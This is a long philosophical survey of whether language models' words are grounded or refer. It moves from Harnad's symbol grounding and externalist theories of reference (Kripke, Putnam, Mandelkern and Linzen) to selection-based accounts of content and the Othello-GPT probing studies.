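If models have no grounding, it is puzzling that people can learn so much from them. Part of Harnad's answer is that the learner already has grounding that the model lacks. If the castaway had a language model on her phone and it warned her about red mushrooms with white spots, she could use the warning as long as she already knew what "red" and "spots" refer to. The model would not need grounding to give the warning, just as a printed field guide doesn't. Harnad calls this way of learning indirect grounding. He thinks models lack even that, because it has to build on words the learner has grounded directly.

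This explains why models are useful to people but not how they get so much right. Harnad offers nine possible reasons for their accuracy, which he presents as hunches. One is that, although a single sentence such as "The cat is on the mat" looks nothing like what it describes, what people say and do not say across an enormous body of text may form a pattern that does resemble the world. A model may detect this pattern where no human reader could.

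Another of Harnad's hunches comes from categorical perception, which makes two greens look more alike than a green and a blue even when the wavelengths differ by the same amount. People who learn to tell cancerous cells from healthy ones show a much weaker version of this effect. So do neural networks, whose internal states for members of a category move closer together as they learn it. Harnad wonders whether something similar helps a language model with categories it knows only from words. He also borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's conjecture that some sentence structures occur in no language because nobody could think them. If so, a model trained on human writing would pick up some of the limits of human thought.

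Harnad believes that such regularities constrain what a model says without connecting its words to anything, but he reports no experiments on language models to test this. The hunch about sentences in bulk is also hard to reconcile with his conclusion. If the pattern in the text resembles the world because people who perceive the world produced it, a causal chain links cats to the model's vector for "cat". He can answer that a camera image also resembles its object and is caused by it, yet means nothing by itself. But an opponent can add a further condition, such as the history of selection that Coelho Mollo and Millière require, and Harnad's argument does not seem to show that only sensorimotor learning could meet it.

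The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio disagreed with Harnad at a talk in Montreal. He said that models have "another kind" of understanding, and that developers could extend the same methods to sensors and eventually to movement. Harnad thinks that nobody can ground a language model from the top down by adding a camera, wheels and arms. In his view, the robot would learn "cat" from actual cats, but the model's vast vocabulary would not have been learned that way, and he sees no way to merge the two. The robot could only look things up in the model, as a person might in an encyclopedia.

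Harnad was more generous in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), an earlier post on his blog, Skywritings. He wrote that a language model that was also an autonomous robot, able to learn to recognise and handle the referents of a MinSet, "would have a shot at it". The two positions are compatible if he means that the robot must do the learning itself. But then it is unclear why reading about cats first should matter. Harnad's tests concern what a system can do with cats and with the word "cat", and a robot that learned the word before it met the animal might pass them all. His claim that such a robot would be a poor model of how people learn to talk is more convincing, because people learn in the opposite order.

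### Abstract words

Critics often argue that perception and action cannot ground abstract words such as "democracy", because nobody can point to what they name. Harnad replies that a definition is grounded if all the content words in it are. "Democracy" could then be grounded through definitions, as "zebra" is, but in more steps. At the Montreal talk, Bengio suggested that people may understand even some content words through their use. Harnad accepts this for the symbols of formal mathematics, but he thinks that for most ordinary words, knowing how a word is used cannot replace knowing what it refers to.

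His reply shows that a learner could in principle acquire abstract words. But a word belongs to a MinSet because of its place in the graph, so it need not name anything visible. If every MinSet included words like "cause" or "good", a learner would have to acquire some of those directly, and it is not obvious what the trials and errors would be.

### Meanings supplied from outside

Taddeo and Floridi, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, set a stricter standard, which they call the zero semantic commitment condition. A solution may not assume that the system has built-in meanings, or let anyone who already has meanings supply them from outside. They had reviewed eight proposals that rely on sensors and movement and concluded that all eight break this rule. They say the hardest problem is the capacity to form representations, which a solution cannot take for granted. The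 feedback about names in Harnad's scheme may also break this rule, because it has to come from somebody who already knows what a horse is.

Their alternative begins with a robot that moves around a laboratory with a light sensor on each side. One part of the robot steers and senses, and enters a particular internal state for each kind of action or input. A second part works only on those states and attaches symbols to them, such as one for the state the robot enters in dark places and another for the state it enters in light ones. At this stage a symbol's meaning is the internal state itself. Nobody has told the robot what to call anything, and its goals play no part.

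Keeping to their rule leaves Taddeo and Floridi with two problems. The robot's symbol stands for one of its own states, which is a case of internal reflection, and a further step is needed to show that it stands for dark places. The robot also can't be wrong at this stage, because even an action it performs incorrectly supplies a meaning. Harnad's island seems to be a better answer to their challenge, because the castaway learns of a mistake from a stomach-ache, without a teacher who already has the concept of a poisonous mushroom. The rule would be far too strict as a test for ordinary speakers, since every child gets words from people who already use them, but it makes more sense as a condition on how meaning could begin.

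### Representation or encounter

Rapaport's example of a hamburger represented inside a computer suggests another objection, that a camera only gives the system more representations. The icons and feature detectors in Harnad's scheme are also inside the system. But Harnad requires the system to be able to recognise and handle actual things, such as horses, which are not representations. In the Skywritings post, he agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the problem concerns referents. They disagree about whether anything besides perception and action could connect a system to those referents.

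Cojocariu (2026), a philosophy student in Bucharest, argues in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that this debate starts from the wrong question. Its participants ask how a word or an internal state gets connected to the world, as if representations lacked that connection. A cat hunting a mouse has no words, yet it follows the mouse's position and speed, and the mouse matters to it. Cojocariu calls this basic grounding and says that it involves no representation. On this view, a child is already connected to cats in this way before she learns the word "cat", and she only has to coordinate the word with a pattern that her own encounters have built up.

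On this view, language models have learned how words relate to other words but have no perception or action to connect them with. Cojocariu adds that theories which explain content by selection became credible because they worked for animals such as frogs, which go hungry if they snap at shadows instead of flies. Training selects a language model for producing suitable language, so any connection to the world belongs to the people who rate its answers. He concludes that no test conducted in words could distinguish real grounding from great skill with language.

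Harnad could accept much of this. He says that once somebody has learned a category directly, it is trivial to learn which word people use for it, and he prefers T3 to T2 because he does not trust tests of talk alone. But he and Cojocariu disagree about whether grounding requires experience. For Cojocariu, organisms achieve grounding in lived experience, while Harnad would count a robot as grounded if it handled cats correctly, even if it felt nothing. Harnad's position seems easier to defend on this point. The cat's success with the mouse is evidence that it tracks the mouse, and it would take a further argument to show that the tracking depends on what the hunt feels like.

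Cojocariu also describes a fixed order of learning, in which a learner first encounters a thing, then learns its label, then uses the label in definitions, and finally uses it to refer. This is too strong if it applies to every word, since most people who talk about Antarctica have never been there. Harnad avoids this problem by requiring direct contact with only some of the things a speaker can name and leaving the rest to description. But description can also fall short, since a pupil who knows only that Peano was a mathematician has never met him and can't describe him in a way that distinguishes him from other mathematicians.

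## The view that words refer through a community of speakers

A pupil who has never met Peano and can't describe him can still refer to him, because the name was passed down from people who could identify him. Philosophers call this explanation externalist, since much of what makes the word refer lies outside the speaker's head. They developed it in the 1970s to explain human speech, and several of them now apply it to language models. If they are right, a model's word "cup" could refer to cups even though the model has never handled one and could not pick one out.

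### Feynman, elms and arthritis

Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, which began as lectures in 1970, argues against the idea that a name refers to whatever best fits the description a speaker has in mind. Someone who has heard of Richard Feynman may know only that he was a famous physicist, which fits Murray Gell-Mann just as well, but when that person says "Feynman", the name still refers to Feynman. Kripke's explanation is that Feynman's parents named him and talked about him to their friends, and the name then passed from speaker to speaker until it reached this person, who doesn't need to remember who passed it on.

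Kripke added a condition that matters for machines. Whoever receives a name has to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. If you hear about Napoleon and name your pet aardvark "Napoleon", you don't meet this condition, so you start a new chain.

Hilary Putnam made a similar case for general words in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, and what they have in mind when they say "elm" would fit a beech equally well. But if one of them points to an elm and calls it a beech, they are wrong, so their word "beech" must refer to beeches. Putnam explained this by a division of linguistic labour, in which some people can tell the trees apart and everyone else relies on them. He also imagined Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew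 chemistry, a speaker on Earth and her double on Twin Earth could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Their words still referred to different liquids, because each community had used the word for the liquid around it.

In 1979 Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts. He described a man who has had arthritis for years and comes to believe it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is a disease of the joints, and he accepts the correction. The man had a false belief about arthritis. Burge then imagined the same man, with exactly the same body and personal history, in a community that uses "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh as well. In that community, his belief is about a different condition, and it could be true. So a person can partly misunderstand a word and still think with the concept their community attaches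 to it.

### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this tradition to language models through the example of Luke, who first hears of Peano from a one-sentence article, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In fact, Kurt Gödel proved it. When Luke texts the claim to a friend, he makes a false statement about Peano, even though the only description he has fits Gödel. If ants traced the same words in the sand, the marks would not refer to anyone.

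Luke's word "Peano" would still refer to Peano even if Luke knew nothing true about him, not even that people in his day called him "Peano". For example, the two men's contemporaries might have called both of them "Georg Kreisel", and later writers might have given them the names we use.

A model might train on the same sentence and then repeat the mistake. Sceptics say that its word "Peano" refers to nobody, because a model receives only the forms of words, and forms do not determine what they stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the forms in the training text have histories, and that those histories fix the referents whether or not the reader can discover them. Luke's word still refers, even though he is mistaken about its history.

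For a model's word to refer in this way, roughly the following must hold:

- The word has a history of use in some community, and that history leads back to the thing.
- The model's use of the word comes from that community's use of it, and does not merely match it by chance.
- The model counts as carrying on the community's practice with the word.

A model that learned "Peano" from human writing easily meets the first two conditions. Most of the dispute is over what it takes to carry on a practice. One suggestion is that a speaker must draw some of the usual inferences, as people who can't recognise an elm still infer that it is a tree. A language model should be able to do this, since links between words are what it learns best. Another suggestion is that the speaker must have the right intention. This could be an implicit intention to use the word for whatever it stands for in one's community,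 which a child can have without being able to say anything about communities or reference. It can't be an intention to refer to whoever fits one's beliefs, or Luke would have referred to Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen leave it open whether a model can have even the implicit intention. They conclude that if models' words do not refer, it is not because models lack senses and limbs.

They end with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that responds to his brainwaves, shows him text and sends his replies. He learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would presumably accept Izzy as a member of their speech community. His case, like that of Sloman's machine that had only a terminal, makes it hard to believe that isolation rules out reference. But Izzy has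 a human brain, and he wants to get out. Someone who thinks that carrying on a practice requires aims of one's own can accept Izzy as a member of the community and still reject the model.

### Can training replace an intention?

In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, the philosopher Steffen Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states and so can't intend anything. He thinks Kripke's condition is meant to secure continuity between other people's past uses of a name and a speaker's own later uses. Once that continuity exists, it is enough that the speaker doesn't decide to use the name differently, since people use names too automatically to form a new intention each time.

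When a person or model learns a word, something must link the new use to earlier speakers' use. In a person this is usually an intention, but Koch argues that training provides the link in a model. Pre-training adjusts the weights until the model uses "Obama" as it is used in the texts, and the model has nothing else to give the name to. Somebody could build a system that departed from human usage, but developers do not train language models that way. Koch extends the argument to words that people could introduce by pointing at samples and meaning "everything of this kind", such as "gold" and "water", and probably social words such as "money".

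Koch writes that models apply words "in just the same way" as their training texts do. Mitchell Green doubts this in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*. Some of those texts record a person looking at a beach ball and calling it red, or apologising to somebody, and a model without perception or obligations does neither. Green is right about the phrase, but the argument requires only that the words refer to the same things, and a blind speaker can use "red" for the same colour as everyone else. Another of his objections seems stronger. If a woman mentioned Barack Obama several times and then told you that she never intended to refer to anyone, you would begin to doubt that she had been talking about Obama, even though she never decided to use the name differently.

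Green thinks there is an easier way to reach the same conclusion. The philosopher J. L. Austin used the term "phatic act" for uttering words as words of a certain vocabulary and grammar. Suppose Green says "Mbwa anabweka", which is Swahili for "the dog barks", without knowing what it means. If he is sensitive to the first word being a noun and the second a verb, he has performed a phatic act. His words keep their ordinary meaning, so he may have said something true without knowing what it was. Dust that happened to settle into the same shapes would not contain words. Since language models are plainly sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings. The argument covers words like "every" and "might", which nobody could have introduced by pointing. It leaves open whether a model understands what it produces or can assert anything.

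But grammar doesn't determine meaning. Another community could have the same grammar as Swahili speakers and use "mbwa" for cats, and Green's sensitivity to nouns and verbs would be no different. His word means "dog" because he got it from people who use it for dogs. The argument from phatic acts therefore seems to rely on the history of words after all, though it requires less of the speaker than Kripke did.

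Jumbly Grindrod reaches a similar view in *Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality* (2024) by setting aside theories of the mind and asking what theories of language require. Gareth Evans's account of names divides speakers into producers, who have dealings with the person named, and consumers, who rely on the producers. A model could at best be a consumer, like nearly everyone who talks about the mathematician Peano. Grindrod also draws on Ruth Millikan, who holds that a word has a function because earlier uses of it helped speakers and hearers coordinate, which led people to keep reproducing it. On this theory, the function belongs to the word, so the word keeps it even when its user has no relevant intention. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply a related idea to the internal states of models.

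### Libraries, photocopiers and Marion Starlight

Perhaps a model's words can refer even if the model isn't a speaker. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without adding new ideas. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) work out what this would mean for reference. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the reference is basic, because somebody with beliefs and intentions produced it. The same name in a printed copy of the biography refers derivatively. If a page falls out of the book and into a faulty photocopier, the name on the photocopy still refers to the poet, although nobody intended to copy it.

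Most of a model's sentences aren't copies of existing ones, so Lederman and Mahowald consider simpler programs. The first copies single words at random from a corpus. Each "Shakespeare" it copies refers to Shakespeare, but the strings it produces have no meaning as sentences, even if one happens to read "Shakespeare was born in 1564". The second copies a sentence from the corpus but swaps in a different name. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", a new sentence that is false but meaningful. The difference is that the second program reliably keeps the structure of the original sentence.

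A program that preserves grammar can still produce nonsense, such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the program must also preserve intelligibility. A language model appears to do so, because it mostly produces intelligible text after training on intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish after training on gibberish. The words of a new sentence would then inherit their reference from the corpus, and the sentence would be meaningful because the process that combined the words is sensitive to whether text makes sense.

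Newly coined names are harder for this view to explain. When asked to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts under the new name, GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but very probably no text in the corpus had ever used it for him. If so, the model could not have inherited the name's reference from earlier speakers.

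Lederman and Mahowald consider four other ways human intentions could give a model's words meaning. The trainers who rate answers might supply the intentions, but a model without that training could probably do the task too. The model's makers might supply them, as the maker of a thermometer intends every reading to stand for a temperature, including readings nobody has thought of. But two teams could build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot produced meaningful text. The user who wrote the prompt might supply the intention, but a random generator could produce the same prompt. The reader is the most promising candidate, but readers can also make sense of words that the wind has formed in sand.

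A simpler account would be that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them. So for anyone who gives this theory some credence, coined names are some evidence that models have intentions. But Kripke allows a speaker to introduce a name by description, and the words in the model's description may all have inherited their reference. If the description fitted only one man, this would explain how the name refers to him without giving the model any new power of reference. However, much of the description also fits Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day. Follow-up questions would help, since a model that kept answering as if Starlight came from Arras and led the Jacobins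 would be keeping track of Robespierre in particular. One exchange can't show how reliably models do this, and the paper calls for further tests.

### The case that a model's words mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend the opposite conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Their two premises are that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't have those intentions.

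Their argument for the first premise begins with Sita, who sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to be saying so. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false. If that is right, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had a more obvious interpretation. Without that intention, nothing would determine whether the word meant the animal or the sports equipment.

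They think the same is true of unambiguous words. Any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so a speaker has to pick out one set of conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and which one Sita is speaking depends partly on her intention. The intention can be implicit. It is enough that she has a separate concept for each kind of bat and that a thought containing one of those concepts leads her to speak.

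This gives Hattiangadi and Schoubye an answer to the appeal to deference. They attribute to Mandelkern and Linzen a principle they call Weak Deference, which says that a use of a word has its conventional meaning if the user acquired the word by interacting with a community that has used it that way. They think this omits something Kripke considered essential, since the aardvark's owner also got "Napoleon" from the community but uses it to name the aardvark. Lucy, their counterpart to Luke, does defer when she repeats what a web page told her about Peano. Reading the page gave her a concept of Peano, which explains her later uses of the name. If she then called her aardvark "Peano", she would need a second concept to explain those uses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model has anything that explains its uses of a name in this way. They add that even a general intention to speak as one's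 community does wouldn't settle which kind of bat one meant.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever drop the appeal to intentions and propose that a system can denote whatever is the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that this picks out the wrong person when many people share a name, as millions share the name Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the dominant source for that name, then on this view a bank's chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer.

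They don't deny that people learn from chatbots. If you ask one whether any mammals can fly and its answer mentions bats, you will naturally read "bat" as the animal, and you may gain a true belief. But they think you are pretending that a competent speaker wrote the answer, and they call the meaning you supply "ersatz meaning".

The argument is weakest in its claims about how models work internally. A model starts with the same embedding for "bat" whatever the word means, but its later vectors for the word can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector regardless of meaning is therefore true only of the initial embedding. The later vectors help cause the words that follow, which is close to what their own account of implicit intention requires. They can reply that vectors are open to endless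 interpretations, so nothing makes one of them about the animal. But the same objection could be raised about Sita's concept, which they simply describe as meaning the animal. The credit score example also seems answerable. Green suggests that a name with several bearers in the training text is ambiguous, that context often settles which one it refers to, and that sometimes there is no answer. The bank's prompt would contain the customer's own record, which is a good reason to say that the name refers to him.

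Another of their arguments uses English*, an imaginary language with the syntax of English but very different meanings. A model trained on the writings of an English* community could end up with the same weights as one trained on ours. They conclude that, contrary to Lederman and Mahowald's claim, models aren't sensitive to intelligibility. But the English* writers would understand their own texts, so the example changes what the texts mean without making them unintelligible. An externalist should expect the two models to match internally but differ in what their words refer to, as Putnam said of speakers on Earth and Twin Earth.

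In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) question how far intentions determine meaning even in human speech. They accept that people have communicative intentions and usually carry them out, but argue that what a person produces can differ from what they had in mind. For example, if you mean to tell a friend to come on Thursday but say "Tuesday", you have told them to come on Tuesday. Stone and Stojnić therefore think a proper theory of human language applies to chatbots without the revised notions of intention and content that other defenders have proposed. Their argument is compatible with the judgment about Sita, because her intention selects between two meanings that "bat" already has. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that words have no meaning without the right intention behind them. They also stress that calling a chatbot's text meaningful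 does not endorse it or imply that the technology is useful.

### Objections from inside the head and from outside the machine

Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy raise a different objection in *On the Referential Capacity of Language Models* (2024), which they call an internalist rejoinder to Mandelkern and Linzen. They accept the argument for a narrow class of expressions, of which names like "Peano" are the clearest, but warn against extending it to language in general. Internalists hold that what a word contributes to a sentence depends mainly on structures in the speaker's mind. In "The book weighs a kilo and has sold a million copies", the weight is that of a single copy but the sales are those of the work, so no one object in the history of the word "book" fits the whole sentence, and a chain of use back to books would not tell you how to understand it.

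An externalist can reply that the community uses "book" in this flexible way and that a model picks up the flexibility from text. That seems right, but it concedes part of the argument. To handle the sentence, a model must have learned how people use "book", and it is not enough to have got the word from people who know what it means.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models don't solve the symbol grounding problem but get around it by using content that people have already grounded. They compare two routes from a person's question to a set of claims about the world:

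Human route: H → C → Pred(W)

Model route: H → C′ → G × C′ → O → Pred(W)

H is the set of situations a person may be in, with what they know and want to find out. On the human route the person consults human writing, C, and interprets it to arrive at propositions about possible worlds, Pred(W). On the model route the person types a prompt, which becomes a string of tokens in C′. A trained model from G processes it and produces an output in O, which the person then interprets. For a situation h, the model route is sound if

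P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

A model is sound if everything a person takes from its output is something an ideal reader could have got from reliable sources. If you ask who proved arithmetic incomplete and the output is "Peano", the ideal reader could not have got that claim from reliable sources, so Floridi and colleagues count it as a hallucination. If the reliable sources were wrong, a model that repeated them would be sound but its output would still be false. The diagram also has an arrow for a person's experience, which runs directly from H to the world, W, but the route through the model has no such arrow.

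The framework neatly describes how models depend on people, but it doesn't settle whether the models' words refer. It defines the last step on the model route as the user's interpretation, so it can't represent any meaning the output might have before someone reads it. Luke also knows about Peano only through content, without any experience of the man, so if models get around the grounding problem by borrowing, he does too. Inherited reference fails the test that Floridi and Taddeo set, because it comes from people who already have meanings. Externalists can admit this, because they aren't trying to explain how the first words got their meaning.

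### What a speaker gets by inheriting a word

If a model's words inherit their reference, the model can be wrong about the things they refer to. Its sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" is false because Peano didn't prove this, whether or not anybody reads it. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, the output isn't strictly false, since it makes no claim. The externalist account fits better with how people check what models write. It also explains Luke's case and the model's in the same way, which is an advantage as long as the worry about intentions can be answered.

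But this kind of reference requires very little. On Lederman and Mahowald's account, even when the program that copies out single words at random produces "elm", the word refers to elms. So you can learn almost nothing about a model from the fact that its words refer. A forester and somebody who knows only that an elm is a tree both refer to elms, but the forester can also sort the trees, predict which will suffer from Dutch elm disease and notice when a label in the park is wrong.

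A text-only model falls somewhere between them. It may have learned that elm leaves are often lopsided at the base and that beech bark is smooth and grey, and it can use this to help someone standing in front of a tree. In that respect its concept is better than that of Putnam's speaker, who couldn't have said what to look for. A model that mixed up the two trees in half its sentences would still refer to elms when it used the word "elm". Burge's patient shows that a speaker can use a word with its usual meaning despite such confusion. But he also accepted his doctor's correction, and a model could get corrections of this kind only in conversation or further training.

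Putnam's division of labour also has a limit, because it allows most speakers to be ignorant only if a few are not. If nobody in a community had ever been able to tell an elm from a beech, there would be no experts to defer to, and the community's two words might not refer to different trees. Some speakers need a better concept than the rest, and we can't tell from a word's history whether a language model could be one of them.

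## The view that structure and training give a model's states their content

To judge how good a language model's concept of an elm is, you have to examine the model's internal states, not just the history of the word. Some researchers think these states get their content from their relations to one another, and others think they get it from training.

### Meaning as a place in a network

According to conceptual role semantics, the meaning of a concept depends on how it interacts with other concepts in thought. Someone with the concept of an elm will infer that an elm has roots, expect it to lose its leaves in autumn and deny that it can swim. In *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in such relations, and that language models probably capture important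 parts of it. The view can explain why words like "unicorn" have meaning even though they refer to nothing.

This view also affects what counts as evidence. Piantadosi and Hill point out that if meaning depends on how a model's internal states relate to each other, establishing what the model means requires examining those states. Its architecture, training data and objective aren't enough. Millière and Buckner warn against a similar shortcut, which they call the "redescription fallacy". This is the argument that because developers pre-trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. Post-training may have given the model other functions, and even a model with no post-training may have learned to translate or do arithmetic as a by-product of prediction.

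Relations among a model's internal states clearly matter to whether it has a good concept of an elm, but it is less clear that they could make the concept be about elms.

### Three objects and one relation

Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that, beyond our own perceptions, we can know mainly the structure of the physical world. Max Newman replied the next year that we learn hardly anything from a claim about structure alone except how many things there are. His objection also applies to a network of internal states.

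Suppose a model has three states, x, y and z, and one relation, S, which holds from x to y and from y to z:

S = {(x, y), (y, z)}

We would like to say that the states stand for a cup, a saucer and a table, and that S stands for "rests on". This fits, because the cup rests on the saucer and the saucer rests on the table. Now change the labels, so that x stands for the table, y for the cup and z for the saucer. The table doesn't rest on the cup, but S could stand for a different relation:

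R′ = {(table, cup), (cup, saucer)}

The new interpretation fits the structure just as well as the old one. There are six ways to match three objects with three states, and you can construct a suitable relation for each of them. You can do the same with the Moon, Napoleon and the number seven. In general, if f assigns a different object to each state, then the relation

R_f = {(f(u), f(v)) : (u, v) ∈ S}

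has exactly the structure of S.

If S had to stand for "rests on", which is a real relation and not just a list of pairs like R′, five of the six assignments would fail. But something would have to make S stand for resting, and adding more states and relations wouldn't do it, because you can relabel those too. Even a real relation may allow more than one assignment. If S ran in both directions and stood for "touches", you could swap the cup and the table and everything would still be true.

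Coelho Mollo and Millière raise much the same difficulty in the 2023 preprint of their paper. Any number of networks of representations could be internally coherent, so something besides coherence has to connect one of them with our world.

### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding that are meant to supply this connection. A state must carry information about a thing, and a process of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

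A state needs more than information about something to represent it. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but every effect carries information about its causes, so by that standard nearly everything would represent something. Requiring that a system use the information, as an animal might use smoke to keep away from fires, helps but doesn't explain how a state can be wrong. Selection explains error because it gives the state a function it can fail to perform. Evolution kept the visual cortex's edge detectors because they responded to edges, so they fail at that function when the illusory edges of Kanizsa's triangle activate them.

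On this view, the state x stands for cups if it carries information about cups and training kept it for that reason. Relabelling the diagram changes neither fact, so the view answers Newman's objection fairly well.

Information about cups reaches a text-only system through a long causal chain. Cups affect what people do, people write about it, and training on the writing changes the model's weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think the length of the chain matters, because people also learn about quarks and ancient cities through instruments and books. But they accept that language models differ substantially from animals in depending completely on such chains.

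### Rewards for accurate answers

Their main argument that language models meet the second condition concerns post-training. Suppose a pre-trained model often names Sydney as the capital of Australia because Sydney appears so often in its corpus. In post-training, raters prefer answers that name Canberra. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely, which strengthens the internal states that help produce them. Because those states help by carrying information about which city is the capital, they gain the function of carrying it. If the model later says "Sydney", it fails by a standard that depends on facts about Australia.

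A model can have states of this kind and make many mistakes, because the states' content depends on what training selected them for. The argument covers only subjects on which the developers rewarded accuracy. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that rewards for helpfulness may extend it somewhat, because whether a response helps often depends on facts about the world. For example, advice about a dripping tap is helpful only if the tap stops dripping.

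Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should determine whether a model's states have content, when pre-training accounts for most of what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content has little to do with being impressive. Many simple organisms have internal states with content, and a complicated system could produce remarkable outputs without having any such states.

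They also accept a stranger consequence. If a new model's randomly set weights happened to match those of a fully trained model exactly, the two models would respond identically to every prompt. On the selection account, the random model's states would at first have no content, because it has no history that could give them functions. Even a little further training would start to give them content. On conceptual role semantics, they would have content from the start, because the relations among the states are the same in both models.

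No experiment on the two models could settle this disagreement. The selection account's conclusion is easier to accept if you distinguish concepts from reference, because the two models would then have the same concepts and differ only in whether their states refer. But some people will still think it absurd that a perfect duplicate could answer a question about Canberra without any of its states being about Canberra.

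### The Othello board

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that pre-training can sometimes be enough. There are many more descriptions than situations, so it can be efficient for a model to track the situation itself. For example, say 50 sentences imply that a door is open and 50 imply that it is shut, and each group has 50 suitable continuations. A model that memorised every acceptable pair of sentence and continuation would have to store 5,000 pairs (2 × 50 × 50). A model that first worked out whether the door was open would need to sort only 200 items, the 100 sentences and the 100 continuations.

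They support this with a result about compression. If a model gives probability P to the token that actually comes next, an efficient code can store that token in about −log₂ P bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/16 takes four. Training a model to predict text better is therefore equivalent to training it to compress text better. They argue that the best way to compress text about a structured domain is to follow the causes that produced it. This last step doesn't follow from the equivalence alone. A network of limited size might rely on shortcuts that work well enough, so testing the claim requires looking at real models.

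The clearest example comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A game transcript lists each move but not the colours of the discs after it. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict moves from these transcripts, without giving it the rules or the board. They could then use probes to recover the board position from the model's activations.

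Li's team had labelled the discs black or white and needed a fairly complicated probe to read them. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a simple linear probe worked if it classified each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. They then altered the model's activations so that a disc counted as "mine" instead of "yours". As Coelho Mollo and Millière report, the model's predictions changed to suit the altered board. This is good evidence that the model was using the information the probe had found.

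Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of tracking the game, because tracking it improved the predictions that training rewarded. They admit that games are special because the rules are explicit, the pieces are few and a move is either legal or not, whereas most writing has no such clear standard. They expect prediction to produce such states only in limited domains.

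Othello-GPT shows that training on sequences can select for representations of a hidden state of affairs, but Othello is a much easier case than the weather. The moves completely determine the position, so a system could work out the board from the transcript alone, whereas a sentence about the weather in Paris doesn't settle whether it is raining there.

A further suggestion seems weaker. Pre-trained models can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, such as a list of towns with their altitudes. Some research on small models indicates that they do something like an internal search for a rule that fits the examples. Coelho Mollo and Millière propose that this search could select activation patterns because they represent the world correctly, without changing any weights. But the model receives no reward or penalty for its answer during a single response, so it is hard to see how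 the altitude of the next town could affect which patterns are selected.

### Recorded lives and frozen models

If selection matters this much, perception and action may matter less than Harnad believes. The 2023 preprint makes this point with an imaginary implant, the sensorigraph, which records everything a person senses and every movement they make. Scientists fit millions of people with one at birth and train a network, the "S-model", on the recordings. It learns to predict each short clip from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next token. Once trained, it could continue a recording of somebody's morning as convincingly as a language model continues a story.

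The S-model's words would have extremely rich links to sights, sounds and movements, but the model itself would never have seen or done anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare it with a language model because both learn from records of other people's dealings with the world. They use the S-model to illustrate their distinction between sensorimotor and referential grounding. They grant that its recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but regard this as a difference of degree.

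The example supports the distinction, but it does not count much against Harnad, because he requires a robot to act on things and learn from the results. It also does not show that the S-model's states would lack reference. If selection for efficient prediction can produce states that track an Othello board, it could presumably produce states that track cups across millions of breakfasts.

By the 2025 revision, Coelho Mollo and Millière had replaced the S-model with real systems. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, which links words to images, but they doubt that this training gives its states the function of tracking anything beyond what the matching requires. SayCan uses a language model to break a spoken instruction into steps that a robot can carry out. The developers did not train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so its states refer to exactly what they referred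 to before it had a robot. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore deny that images or a body are sufficient for referential grounding. They also deny that either is necessary, because a text-only system can already meet both conditions. But they think that training a model on the results of its own actions could add to whatever reference it already had.

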